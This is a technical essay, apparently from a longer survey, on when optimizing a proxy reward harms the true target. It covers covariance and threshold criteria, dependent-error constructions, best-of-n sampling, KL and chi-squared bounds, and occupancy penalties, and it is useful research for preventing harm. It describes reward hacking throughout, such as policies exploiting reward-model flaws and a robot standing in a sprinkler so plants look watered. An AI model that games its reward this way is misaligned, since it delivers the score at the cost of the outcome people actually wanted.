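Independent error cannot push the expected target below the baseline, but few real errors are independent. A review printed under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes this its main objection. The reviewer argues that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that approximates the target well in the ordinary domain that led someone to choose it may be unrelated to the target elsewhere, or even move in the opposite direction. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy humans, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. An expert who reads a research proposal usually judges its quality well, unless the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect errors like these to behave like random noise.

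An error that depends on the target isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true value. This proxy ranks outcomes exactly as the target does, however large the constant. A proxy that doubles every true value is harmless too, even though its error equals the target and so depends on it completely. Whether a proxy does harm depends on how its error relates to the target among the outcomes that optimization favours.

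### The covariance criterion

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights each response by exp(λU), where λ = 1/β grows as optimization gets harder. The expected target is then

E_λ[V] = E[V · exp(λU)] / E[exp(λU)],

where both averages on the right are over the reference policy. Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of U in the numerator and in the denominator, and the quotient rule gives

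dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[UV] − E_λ[U] · E_λ[V] = Cov_λ(U, V).

The target therefore rises exactly as long as the proxy and target have positive covariance under the reweighted policy. This holds for any kind of error, provided the averages exist.

Because U = V + X, the covariance equals Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X). If V and X are independent, they stay independent after reweighting, so the second term is zero and the target never falls. If they are dependent, the target falls only where Cov_λ(V, X) is below −Var_λ(V), which means that the error drops by more than one unit per unit of V in the best straight-line fit. A weaker negative relation only slows the gain.

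At λ = 0 the reweighted policy is the reference policy, so a correlation measured on ordinary outputs shows only whether the first small step helps. Suppose that 49% of a model's responses are useless (U = 0, V = 0), 50% are good (U = 1, V = 1), and 1% exploit a flaw in the proxy (U = 2, V = −1). The correlation between proxy and target is then 0.83. As λ increases, the expected target rises from 0.49 to a peak of 0.70 at λ = 1.5, where exploits make up 7% of responses and the covariance is zero. Beyond a λ of about 2.8, the expected target is below its starting value, and as λ grows without bound, the share of exploits approaches 100%.

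For a language model, the reweighting happens separately for each prompt, so the relevant covariance is among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to all answers to easy questions, and those answers also tend to be good. Its scores may correlate well with quality across a dataset and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

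*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the criterion to tune a softened form of best-of-n sampling, which picks among n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(λU) instead of always taking the top one. The method looks for the best λ at the point where the covariance between the target and the proxy's ranking reaches zero. This requires measuring the target on a sample of outputs, which the paper proposes to do once, with a judge or reward model too expensive for routine use.

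### Raising a threshold

A threshold on the proxy has its own version of the criterion. Raising the threshold t slightly removes the outcomes that score exactly t. The average target among the remaining outcomes goes up if the removed ones were worse than that average, and down if they were better. In symbols,

dE[V | U ≥ t]/dt = h(t) · (E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V | U = t]),

where h(t) is the rate at which surviving outcomes drop out as the threshold rises. An employer who raises the pass mark of an exam from 50 to 60 improves the intake if candidates in the fifties are worse than the average of those above them. This can be true even if some candidates near 100 are cheats. Further increases eventually remove honest candidates and leave a growing share of cheats, and the average falls.

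Thresholds, best-of-n sampling and exponential reweighting all treat outcomes with equal proxy scores alike. Their effect on the expected target therefore depends only on the distribution of proxy scores and on the curve E[V | U = u], the average target value at each score. If this curve never falls, optimizing harder with any of the three methods never lowers the expected target. This holds even if the proxy has large errors on individual outcomes.

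### The jointly normal case

In a jointly normal world the curve is a straight line. Let a be the variance of the target V, b the variance of the error X, and c their covariance. With means of zero,

E[V | U = u] = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · u.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the expected target above a high threshold t grows like this slope times t. The slope is the covariance of U and V divided by the variance of U, so it is positive whenever the proxy and target are positively correlated. Optimizing such a proxy therefore never hurts, however hard anyone does it. The covariance criterion gives the same answer, because reweighting a joint normal distribution by exp(λU) shifts the means without changing the variances or covariances, and the expected target becomes λ(a + c).

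Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error (a > b). This guarantees a positive slope, since c cannot be below −√(ab), but it isn't necessary. An independent error with four times the target's variance still gives a slope of 1/5. The slope is negative only when c is below −a. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and every increase in the threshold lowers the target's expected value. Measuring the correlation under the reference policy would reveal this in advance, because the correlation is already negative there.

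They also report that a negative covariance between target and error improves the expected target at a given threshold, as long as the target's variance a exceeds the error's variance b. With a = 4 and b = 1, the expected target rises by 0.88 per unit of proxy score when the covariance c is −0.5, by 0.80 when c is 0 and by 0.71 when c is 1. But a negative covariance also narrows the spread of proxy scores, so fewer outcomes reach the threshold. If the optimizer instead keeps a fixed share of outcomes, the order reverses. Keeping the top 1% raises the expected target by 4.7, 4.8 and 5.0 for the same three values of c.

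The correlation between proxy and target among the selected outcomes still fades to zero, as it does with independent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for large t it is approximately

(a + c) · √(a + b + 2c) / (t · √(ab − c²)).

The correlation within the selected group vanishes because the range of scores narrows. Outcomes above a very high threshold bunch just over it, with a spread in U of about (a + b + 2c)/t, while the spread of V at any given score doesn't shrink. The remaining differences in U are soon too small to predict much about V. The vanishing correlation is therefore no evidence of harm. The threshold criterion, which compares outcomes just at the cut-off with the average above it, is a better check.

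Heavy tails don't necessarily change this. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests replacing independence with an elliptical distribution, in which the contours of equal probability are ellipses, as they are for a joint normal. One way to produce such a distribution is to give each outcome a scale S and set V = S · A and X = S · B, where A and B are independent normals. S could be the ambition of a plan, which Kwa and Thomas gave as a reason to doubt independence. At any fixed S, the shrinkage formula gives an expected target of kU, where k is the variance of A divided by the summed variances of A and B. Since k doesn't depend on S, the formula also holds when S varies. If S has a very heavy tail, V and X do too, but the expected target still rises by k for every unit of proxy, provided the averages are finite. On its own, this form of dependence therefore leaves the proxy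 useful at every level of selection.

### A coupling that drives the target to its minimum

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a dependence that does the opposite. The target V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never negative, and outcomes with low V tend to receive larger errors. In its simplest form the error is

X = (1 + E/V)^(1/s),

where E is another exponential variable with mean 1, independent of V. When V is close to zero, E/V is usually enormous. Over all outcomes, the error follows a power law, with P(X > x) = 1/xˢ for x ≥ 1.

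Very high scores come almost entirely from the error, because V has an exponential tail that is much lighter than the error's. But large errors occur mostly where V is small. Among outcomes with an error above x, the average V is exactly 1/xˢ. Among outcomes with a score above a high threshold t, the average V approaches 1/tˢ, so it falls from the baseline of 1 toward the minimum of 0 as t rises.

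For s = 3, proxy and target start with a correlation of 0.65, and numerical integration gives the following course:

| Threshold on U | Share that passes | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 7% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.001 |

Selecting the top 1% by proxy score more than triples the target, but selecting the top 0.03% reduces it to almost nothing. A designer who tested the proxy by keeping the best of a hundred outputs would see an excellent result and could miss the failure under stronger selection.

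The separate distributions of V and X don't determine this outcome, so knowing how heavy their tails are isn't enough to predict the loss when the error may depend on the target. If X had the same power law but were independent of V, the target would return to the baseline of 1. If X instead increased with V, the proxy would rank every outcome correctly and the target would grow without limit.

Lighter tails speed up the eventual decline in this example, since 1/tˢ falls faster for a larger s. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that this differs from the case of independent error. It happens because the construction links V to the error's rank rather than its size. When large errors are rarer, an error of a given size ranks higher and so comes with a lower V. A lighter tail also delays the start of the decline, because outcomes with a truly high V can compete with the errors for longer.

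### Unbiased evaluators that mislead

The error in that construction systematically favours bad outcomes. One might hope that an unbiased evaluator, whose error averages zero at every value of V, would be safe if extreme errors were rare enough. In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a co-author wrote that they wouldn't be surprised by a theorem along these lines, in which light-tailed error at every value of V rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

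Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the target V is standard normal. The proxy equals V when V is below −1 or above 1. In between, it adds normal noise with mean zero and variance 4. If the same noise applied at every value of V, the expected target would rise by a fifth of a unit for each unit of proxy, without limit. Removing the noise from the extreme values of V makes the proxy more accurate, but the expected target no longer grows without limit as the proxy rises.

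An excellent outcome now passes the threshold t only if V reaches t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). A mediocre outcome needs only enough noise, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 reaches t with a probability of roughly exp(−t²/8). At a high threshold, almost every outcome that passes is therefore mediocre. When selection succeeds with independent noise, it relies on good outcomes being overestimated as often as mediocre ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that very good plans may be easier to evaluate, as formal proofs are, but in this example selection fails because good outcomes are scored exactly.

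The expected target goes to 1, the upper edge of the noisy band. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that it goes to 0, the baseline. Mediocre outcomes with a higher V need slightly less luck to pass the threshold, and when the threshold is high, that small difference makes them much more likely to pass. At t = 40, an outcome with V = 1 is about 20,000 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. As the threshold rises, the expected target first climbs to about 0.74 at a threshold near 1, drops to about 0.32 near 4, and then rises slowly towards 1.

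The intended conclusion holds with a small change to the example. If the noise affects only outcomes with V between −1 and 0, the expected target returns to the baseline of 0. If the noise affects only outcomes with V between −2 and −1, its limit is −1, which is worse than choosing at random. In every version, the error is unbiased and has light tails.

The losses can also be unlimited. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to construct an unbiased evaluator that leads to results worse than random, and its technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, describes a solution. The error has a random sign, and its size grows quickly as V falls. For example, let V have density ½ · exp(−|v|), so that its average is zero. Outcomes with V ≥ 0 get a proxy score of V. Outcomes with V < 0 get an error of +(V² + |V|) or −(V² + |V|), each with probability one half. The evaluator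 is unbiased at every V, but each outcome with V < 0 has an even chance of a proxy score of V², which is 100 for an outcome worth −10.

An outcome passes the threshold t if V is at least t, which has probability ½ · exp(−t), or if V is below −√t and the error is positive, which has probability ¼ · exp(−√t). As t rises, the second case soon becomes far more common. The evaluator underrates bad outcomes as often as it overrates them, but only the overrated ones can pass. The expected target among passing outcomes is 0.67 at a threshold of 1, falls below the baseline between 2 and 3, and reaches −3.9 at 9 and −11 at 100.

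According to *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the same strategy works for any distribution of V that has a finite mean and no lower limit. The paper then poses the problem of finding an example in which the error's variance is also bounded at every value of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction with unlimited harm meets this condition because its error has the same variance at every value of V. So neither unbiasedness nor a bound on the error's variance protects against unlimited loss if the target has no lower limit.

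Dependent error may also explain what happens to real reward models. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under hard optimization, which light-tailed independent error cannot produce under a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues' tests suggest that reward models have light tails, so they infer that error and target depend on each other. They suggest that policies that optimize for high error may activate features of the proxy that are undesirable according to the target. They propose looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that high-scoring responses would at least be no worse than others. They also acknowledge that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

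### Four shapes of the target curve

A dependent error can bend the target curve in many ways, but simple proxies produce only a few shapes. Khalaf and colleagues list four:

- Monotonic improvement: the target rises throughout.
- Reward hacking: the target rises and then falls.
- Reward grokking: the target falls and then rises.
- Immediate decline: the target falls from the start.

Their main theorem is that the expected value of any bounded target under best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as n increases. It also covers a variant that draws a Poisson-distributed number of samples, and other families of policies in which harder optimization steadily shifts probability towards higher scores.

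The theorem as printed is too broad. Suppose the target is 1 for responses with proxy scores below the 50th percentile or between the 80th and 99th, and 0 for all others. The expected target under best-of-n sampling is then 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. It is 0.69 for one draw, falls to 0.58 for three, rises to 0.82 for fifteen and falls again to 0.37 for a hundred. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

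An extra condition repairs it. Let q be a response's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let m(q) be the average target at that rank. If m is smooth, integration by parts gives

dE_n[V]/dn = ∫₀¹ m′(q) · qⁿ · log(1/q) dq.

The effect of an additional draw is a weighted integral of the slope of m. Suppose m rises up to some rank r and falls beyond it. Dividing the integral by rⁿ replaces qⁿ with (q/r)ⁿ and doesn't change the integral's sign. As n grows, this factor shrinks for ranks below r, where the slope is positive, and grows for ranks above r, where the slope is negative. The divided integral can therefore only decrease, so it changes sign at most once, from positive to negative. If m falls and then rises, the same argument shows that the sign changes at most once, from negative to positive. The four shapes are therefore the only possibilities if the average target turns at most once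 as the proxy rank increases.

Khalaf and colleagues tell the shapes apart by the slope of m at its two ends. By their rule, for example, a positive slope at the bottom and a negative one at the top produce reward hacking. The slope at the top determines how the curve ends, because with many draws nearly all the weight lies there. But the slope at the very bottom is a poor guide to how the curve starts, because at n = 1 the weight is spread over all ranks and is greatest at q = 0.37. If m climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranks and then declines steadily to 0, a second draw already lowers the expected target from 0.50 to 0.37.

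| Average target as proxy rank rises | Possible curves under best-of-n |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking, or immediate decline if the peak comes early |
| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking, or monotonic improvement if the low point comes early |
| Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

To test the second pattern, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a small language model. They made the proxy equal to the target except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower target value. As n increased, the expected target rose and then fell. Even when the proxy was wrong for only the top 5% of responses, softened best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen λ gave a 10% higher expected target than ordinary best-of-n sampling once n reached about 50.

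Their tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for the setting where the derivative of the expected target is zero, and relies on there being only one. In the counterexample with four bands of ranks, the derivative is also zero near n = 3, where the expected target is at a local minimum. Checking for extra zeros requires knowing the shape of m, and the part of m that matters most moves to higher ranks as n grows. The weight in the integral is greatest at q = exp(−1/n), which is about the 90th percentile for ten draws and the 99.9th for a thousand. Predicting the effect of going beyond a thousand draws therefore requires measuring the target on responses that the reference policy produces about once in a thousand attempts.

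## How accurate the proxy is where the optimizer goes

Developers usually check a proxy on typical outputs of the reference policy. Optimization then shifts the policy towards outputs that were rare in the check, where the proxy may be much less accurate. Extremal Goodhart arises from this mismatch. The possible damage depends on coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy gives to the outputs that optimization favours.

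*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The target is the probability that a response is acceptable. The proxy weights this probability at 60% and an irrelevant score at 40%.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Target V | Irrelevant score | Proxy U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
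| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy does well in an ordinary test. Its correlation with the target is 0.88, and when two random responses differ, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time. But it gives its highest score to C, the worst response. As the KL penalty goes to zero, the optimal policy comes to produce only C, and the expected target falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

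Best-of-n sampling picks C whenever C is among the draws. The expected target value is 0.84 with four draws, below the baseline with 19, and 0.47 with 100. A developer who checked the proxy on 20 random responses would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing C.

### How common a rare output can become

Best-of-n sampling can only return a response it has drawn. The chance that a given response appears among n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in one draw, so best-of-n can raise the probability of any response at most n-fold. Ten draws raise C's probability from 2% to 18%, just under the limit of 20%. The same limit applies to every rule for picking one of n draws. For instance, *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) studies a rule that adds random noise to the scores to protect the people whose judgments trained the reward model, and the limit follows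 from the paper's formula for the resulting policy.

Now let L be any loss that is never negative. Since no probability grows more than n-fold,

E[L] under best-of-n ≤ n · E[L] under the reference policy.

If the reference policy's responses cause 0.001 units of harm on average, the response the proxy ranks highest out of 100 causes at most 0.1 on average, even if the proxy rewards harm. This limit is useful for rare disasters, but it is too loose to tell us much about ordinary mediocrity. For example, if the target is standard normal, the average shortfall below the mean is 0.4, so the limit for ten draws is 4, but even deliberately picking the worst of ten would give an average shortfall of only 1.54.

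A KL penalty limits the optimal policy much less. If proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, the policy can make a response up to exp(1/β) times as likely as it was before optimization, which is nearly 500 million times at β = 0.05.

### Chi-squared divergence

Let w be the ratio π/π₀, which is how many times likelier a response is under the new policy than under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is

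χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π₀[(w − 1)²] = E_π₀[w²] − 1.

Some authors use half this value. The full value also equals the average of w over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of w over the same outputs. Keeping only the top 1% of responses makes each remaining response 100 times as likely, so χ² is 99.

Chi-squared divergence matters here because it limits how much the proxy's average error can grow. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

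E_π|X| = E_π₀[w|X|] ≤ √(E_π₀[X²]) · √(1 + χ²).

The first factor on the right is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, which a developer can estimate from typical outputs. If this factor is 0.1, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.2 when χ² is 3, and at most 1 when χ² is 99. The expected target is at least the expected proxy score minus the bound. The bound is exact when the size of the error is proportional to w, which means the proxy is most wrong about the responses that gain the most probability.

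For best-of-n sampling without repeated responses, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. When n is 100, the average error of the selected response is therefore at most 7.1 times the original root-mean-square error.

A limit on KL divergence gives less protection against rare errors, as the results on heavy-tailed rewards showed. A limit on chi-squared divergence (χ²) restricts increases in tiny probabilities much more tightly, as does a limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals log(1 + χ²). For example, if a response has a probability of one in a million, best-of-ten sampling can raise it to at most one in 100,000. Best-of-ten sampling has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats and a χ² of 4.3. Another policy with the same χ² could raise the response's probability to 0.2%, and one with the same KL divergence could raise it to 13%.

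How much this difference matters depends on the tail of the error. If the error is normal with standard deviation σ, the earlier KL bound implies that the average error for the best of 1,000 is at most 3.4σ, compared with 22σ from the chi-squared bound. Jain and colleagues assume normal errors and prove that selection with an implicit KL penalty can then match the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only a known mean squared error, and note that in their setting a KL penalty can fail to achieve this guarantee whatever the value of β. If the error has a power-law tail like 1/t², its mean square is infinite and the chi-squared bound gives no limit.

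### Guarantees from a known correlation

Developers may not know a proxy's error in absolute terms, but they may have an estimate of its correlation with the target. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation is r under the reference policy, with r above zero. They prove that if the proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the target's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. In fact, r is at least √(1 − ε), because the best straight-line prediction of the target from the proxy has a mean squared error of (1 − r²) times that variance, and the proxy's own error can't be lower.

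Let u be the gain in the average proxy score over the reference policy, and v the gain in the target, both in standard deviations under the reference policy. The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues is

v ≥ (u − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen it to

v ≥ ru − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − u²).

The sharper version follows from splitting the target into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder. With both quantities in standard units, V = rU + √(1 − r²) · E, where E has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with U under the reference policy. If the new policy shifts the average of U by u and the average of E by e, the target gains ru + √(1 − r²) · e. These shifts are the components of w − 1 along the perpendicular directions U and E, and χ² is the squared length of w − 1. So u² + e² ≤ χ², and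 the average of E can fall by at most √(χ² − u²).

For a proxy with r = 0.8 and a policy that gains two standard deviations of proxy score, the guarantees are:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

A pass-or-fail proxy shows where the difference between 1.6 and −0.48 comes from. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's responses pass. A policy that produces only passing responses, in their original proportions, has u = 2 and χ² = 4, and its target gain is exactly 1.6. Another policy that produces only some of the passing responses, with a total probability of 1/17 under the reference policy, also has u = 2, but its χ² is 16. These responses get the same proxy score as the other passing ones, but if they happen to be bad, the target can end up 0.48 standard deviations below the baseline.

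Both guarantees reach zero at χ² = u²/(1 − r²), so the refinement guarantees larger gains but doesn't show that any additional policy is an improvement. This break-even point rises steeply with the correlation, from 1.3u² at r = 0.5 to 2.8u² at r = 0.8 and 50u² at r = 0.99. Since χ² is never below u², the guarantees for a weakly correlated proxy reach zero after only a little drift that doesn't raise the proxy score.

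In Gans's example, the policy that produces only C has a proxy gain of 1.25 standard deviations and a χ² of 49. The refined bound is −2.19 standard deviations, and the target falls by that amount. The bound is exact because, with only three responses, the policy has no other direction in which to drift.

A policy can be good even if its bound is negative. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both proxy and target, yet their bound is never positive. In these environments, part of the proxy's variation comes from situations the agent can't influence. Neither guarantee covers a policy that does things the reference policy never does. The correlation doesn't constrain the target there, so the loss could be arbitrarily large.

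### Agents that act over many steps

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the relevant distribution is over responses. An agent that acts repeatedly also changes the situations it will face, so Laidlaw and colleagues apply their bound to the occupancy measure. This is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting less.

Two policies can choose similar actions in every situation and still have very different occupancy measures. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step eventually drives the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing differences in action choices can't guarantee improvement on the target in general. For almost any such penalty, they construct an environment where a policy does better than the reference policy on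 the penalized proxy but worse on the target.

They tested their approach in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the target under the reference policy:

- Traffic: the highway example from earlier, with average speed as the proxy.
- Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits some political costs.
- Glucose: the agent doses insulin, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
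- Chatbot: the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion plays the part of the target.
- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.

The table gives the median target score over five training runs, where higher is better. For the two penalties, it uses the penalty strength that worked best.

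| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

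Optimizing the proxy scored below the baseline in all five environments without a penalty and above it in all five with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, though only slightly above in the pandemic and chatbot environments. In the glucose simulator, most of the benefit came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48,900. In the tomato grid, the choice of divergence mattered more, with scores of 9.17 for chi-squared and 6.86 for KL.

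These figures are favourable because they use the best penalty strength, and finding it requires measuring the target. The choice can matter a great deal. In the traffic simulator, a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one scored −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty.

### Coverage and the number of draws

To get a good result, the search has to find good outputs as well as avoid overrated ones. Huang and colleagues analyse both requirements for best-of-n sampling. They compare it with a better policy π*, such as one that always answers correctly, and define regret as the expected target under π* minus the expected target under the method being evaluated. Their coverage coefficient C equals 1 + χ²(π*‖π₀). A large C means the reference policy π₀ rarely produces the responses that make π* good.

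Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy. If target and proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-n is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

C/n + ε√n.

With more draws, the term C/n shrinks because a good response is more likely to be among them, while the term ε√n grows because they also include more responses that the proxy badly overrates. For C = 4 and ε = 0.01, ignoring the constants and logarithms, the sum is lowest at about 86 draws, where it is 0.14. At 10,000 draws it is 1, which is no guarantee.

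Regret can actually grow with √n. Suppose one response has probability 1/n and a target value of 0, while all others are worth ε√n. The proxy scores the others correctly but puts the bad response just above them, so its root-mean-square error is about ε. The bad response appears among n draws about 63% of the time, and best-of-n picks it whenever it appears, so the expected regret is about 0.63ε√n. With ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the other responses are worth 1, and optimizing the proxy loses about 63% of that value on average, even though the proxy's root-mean-square error is only about 0.01.

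With the best choice of n, the regret bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the proxy improves, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. No method can guarantee a regret below ¼ε√C, which is 0.005 in the numerical example. Huang and colleagues also describe a sampling method with a chi-squared penalty that keeps regret within a constant factor of this limit.

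The bound for best-of-n is tighter if π* makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. The term C/n then becomes exp(−n/M). This condition covers tasks where answers are either right or wrong. If a quarter of the reference policy's answers are right, a policy that produces only those answers has M = 4. With ε = 0.01, 18 draws reduce the bound to about 0.05, again ignoring constants.

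Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n on questions with known answers, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On three math and science benchmarks, they picked the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses. Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve combinations of benchmark and reward model, in one case by 42% relative to the reference policy. It fell by 5.6% in the other two, both with the smallest reward model, although one of these declines was about as large as its margin of error. So even very strong selection often stays far from the worst case. But accuracy might have been higher with fewer draws, since in one of the settings where they varied n, it rose and then fell.

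### Judging by win rate

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks responses, so doubling every proxy score changes the proxy's squared error but not the response that best-of-n picks. For this reason, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) replaces squared error with pairwise error, which is how often the proxy and target disagree about which of two random responses is better. It also replaces the expected target with the win rate, which is the chance that the chosen response is truly better than a random one from the reference policy, counting ties as half.

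They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal on these measures. They attribute the earlier negative result to its assumptions rather than to a fundamental weakness of the method. Too many draws can still lead to reward hacking.

The n-fold limit on probabilities shows why. If the proxy's scores have no ties, the best of n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) according to the proxy. Selection can raise the rate of disagreement between proxy and target at most n-fold, so for a pairwise error δ,

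true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − nδ.

With δ = 0.001, this guarantees a win rate of about 94% for 31 draws but guarantees nothing for 1,000. In Gans's example, the pairwise error is 0.039, and with enough draws, best-of-n nearly always returns C, which has a true win rate of only 1%.

Win rate is a reasonable measure of ordinary quality, particularly when people can compare responses but can't score them, but it doesn't account for how bad a losing response is. A policy that beats the reference policy 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a win rate of 99%, however bad the catastrophe is. Sriraman and Block likewise show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small regret in the expected target.

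### When a proxy can be accurate everywhere

Coverage would not matter if the proxy were accurate for every possible output. If the proxy score is never more than c above or below the target value, then however hard anyone optimizes, the output with the highest score has a target value within 2c of the best possible. Its value is at most c below its score, its score is at least as high as that of the truly best output, and the best output's score is at most c below the best output's value.

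A low average error guarantees a low error on every output only if every output is common enough. If the average absolute error is δ and no output has a probability below p, no single error can exceed δ/p. For a fixed reference policy that gives every output some probability, a sufficiently low average error therefore guarantees low regret. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one of them has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. An average error low enough to rule out a large mistake on that response is unattainable, and no sample of ordinary outputs could verify it.

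Uniform accuracy is realistic when there are few options and people can test each of them. Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 independent pass-or-fail trials on each of 1,000 designs. With 99% confidence, every measured success rate is within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate, so the design with the best measured rate is at most 5 points worse than the best design. The margin for a single design would be 1.6 points, so searching among 1,000 reduces accuracy only slightly, because each design has its own data.

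It is also realistic when the same reliable procedure works on all outputs. A proof checker applies the same rules to a bizarre proof as to a familiar one, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how often the reference policy would write that proof.

Knowing the target's structure can sometimes replace direct tests. Liu and colleagues study a version of their method in which the target is a weighted sum of known features. If the features vary enough in ordinary data to reveal their weights, those weights also determine the target's value in situations nobody has observed. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the same formula still holds there. For example, a formula that predicts basketball ability from height may work for most players but fail for Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record.

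None of these conditions holds for a reward model that is trained on a sample of ordinary responses and then used to score whatever a stronger search finds. Laidlaw and colleagues also reject a uniform error limit as a general assumption, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy and target differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Such a proxy's accuracy on the reference policy's outputs justifies optimizing it only until the growth in possible error outweighs the gain in score.

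## Goods the proxy leaves out and limits on what can be had together

A proxy can be exactly right about everything it measures and still do harm. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because that included his food. His wish reflected the proper value of gold but left out the value of food. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with this story to illustrate an incomplete objective.

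Leaving a good out of the proxy does harm only if that good competes with the measured ones. A factory manager who is paid only for output has no reason to prop open the fire doors unless keeping them shut slows production. If it does, the manager is paid for the extra output and loses nothing for making the factory less safe. This failure requires only a tradeoff between the goods, not noise in the proxy or a rare outcome that the proxy misjudges.

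### Ten units and three targets

Suppose an optimizer divides ten units of a resource between two goods, a and b, starting from an even split. The proxy is U = a, so the optimizer gradually moves everything to a. The cost depends on the target V:

| a | b | V = a + b | V = √a + √b | V = log a + log b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
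| 9.999 | 0.001 | 10 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 | −∞ |

With V = a + b, the goods are perfect substitutes. Each new unit of a makes up for the lost unit of b, so V does not fall. With square roots, each good matters more the scarcer it is, but losing b altogether lowers V by only a finite amount, and the final loss is 29%. With logarithms, no amount of a can make up for losing all of b, and the loss is unlimited.

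The last result changes if b has a lower limit. If a law or a physical constraint keeps b at 1 or more, the logarithmic target stops falling at 2.20. If the limit is one millionth of a unit, the target stops falling at about −11.5. The proxy, the resource and the optimizer are the same in every case, so the outcome depends on how well one good substitutes for the other and on how far the omitted good can fall.

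The harm also depends on the starting point. With one unit of a and nine of b, the square-root target starts at 4. It rises to 4.47 at the even split, returns to 4 when a reaches 9, and falls below its starting value only when the last unit of b is exchanged for a.

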